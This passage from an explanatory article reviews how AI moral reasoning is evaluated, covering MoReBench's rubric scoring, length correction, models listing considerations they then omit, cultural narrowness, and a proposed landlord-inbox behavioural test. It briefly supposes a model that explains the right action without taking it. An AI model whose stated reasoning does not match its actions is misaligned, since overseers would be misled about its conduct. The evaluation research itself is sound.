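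A second expert reviewed each set of criteria, and the researchers checked that they didn't reward one conclusion over another. For 30 dilemmas, two groups of experts wrote good answers that argued for opposite sides. Their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of a possible 1, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores are a useful benchmark because even specialists' careful answers fell well short of full marks. Experts also wrote deliberately weaker answers for the same dilemmas, and the scores distinguished the levels of quality. This is close to half of the four-version experiment, since it varied the reasoning but did not separately control the style.

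The researchers partly corrected for length, because a model that writes more has more chances to meet a criterion. In one version of the score, an answer twice as long gets half the credit. This correction is crude because the extra text may contain good reasons.

*MoReBench* mainly marked the reasoning that models write before their final answer. On average, models met 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those on weighing conflicting considerations. (The paper's text gives lower averages, but these two match its figures for the individual models.) In one dilemma, students depend too much on an AI chess tutor, but reducing its help might hurt them in a tournament. According to Scale AI's account of the study, GPT-5-mini weighed these concerns against each other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered without weighing them. The gap between 81 and 48 per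 cent may exaggerate the difference in ability, because some criteria only require a model to avoid a fault, and an empty response would meet those.

Zhu and Lazar, who found many of the criteria too narrow, also tried to separate knowing what matters from writing a good answer. They had models write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done. The criteria by Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89 per cent of the experts' criteria, and those by GPT-5.4 covered 88 per cent. When the same models answered the dilemmas, they scored about 70 per cent, so both could identify considerations that they left out of their answers.

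Much weaker models did nearly as well. Criteria written by Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7 per cent. Yet a Mistral 7B model almost never gave the same verdict across all of Oh and Demberg's rewordings. Many of their cases were closely balanced, but the contrast suggests that listing relevant considerations is much easier than using them to reach a consistent verdict. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that marking against criteria can't test whether a recommendation follows from the rest of the argument.

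### What written answers leave out

These evaluations all depend on what a model writes. A person like Julie, who always does the right thing but can't say why, would score poorly on *MoReBench* and might not be able to list five important facts for Kilov and colleagues. A model could have the opposite problem and explain the right action without taking it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that how well a model understands moral concepts doesn't predict whether it will act on them. In about two in five of *MoReBench*'s dilemmas, the model is the one who has to act, but it is scored on its reasoning about the decision, and nothing happens as a result of what it decides.

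The standards are also culturally narrow. More than half of *MoReBench*'s experts were American and another 17 per cent were British, and nearly all the theories behind the 69 surveyed papers come from Western philosophy and psychology. Haas and colleagues think researchers may need an international effort to develop tests for different cultures.

Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing models on all the unedited information that a working AI system receives, not just the part that raises a moral question. For example, researchers could ask a model to work through a landlord's inbox of 200 messages and send final notices to tenants who are behind on rent. In one message, about a broken boiler, a neighbour mentions that one of these tenants has been in hospital for a month. The researchers would judge the model by whether it sends that tenant the notice, holds it back or asks the landlord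 what to do, not by its prose. They would then repeat the test without the neighbour's remark to check whether it made the difference. People would have to do the same task for comparison, since a busy office worker might miss the remark too.
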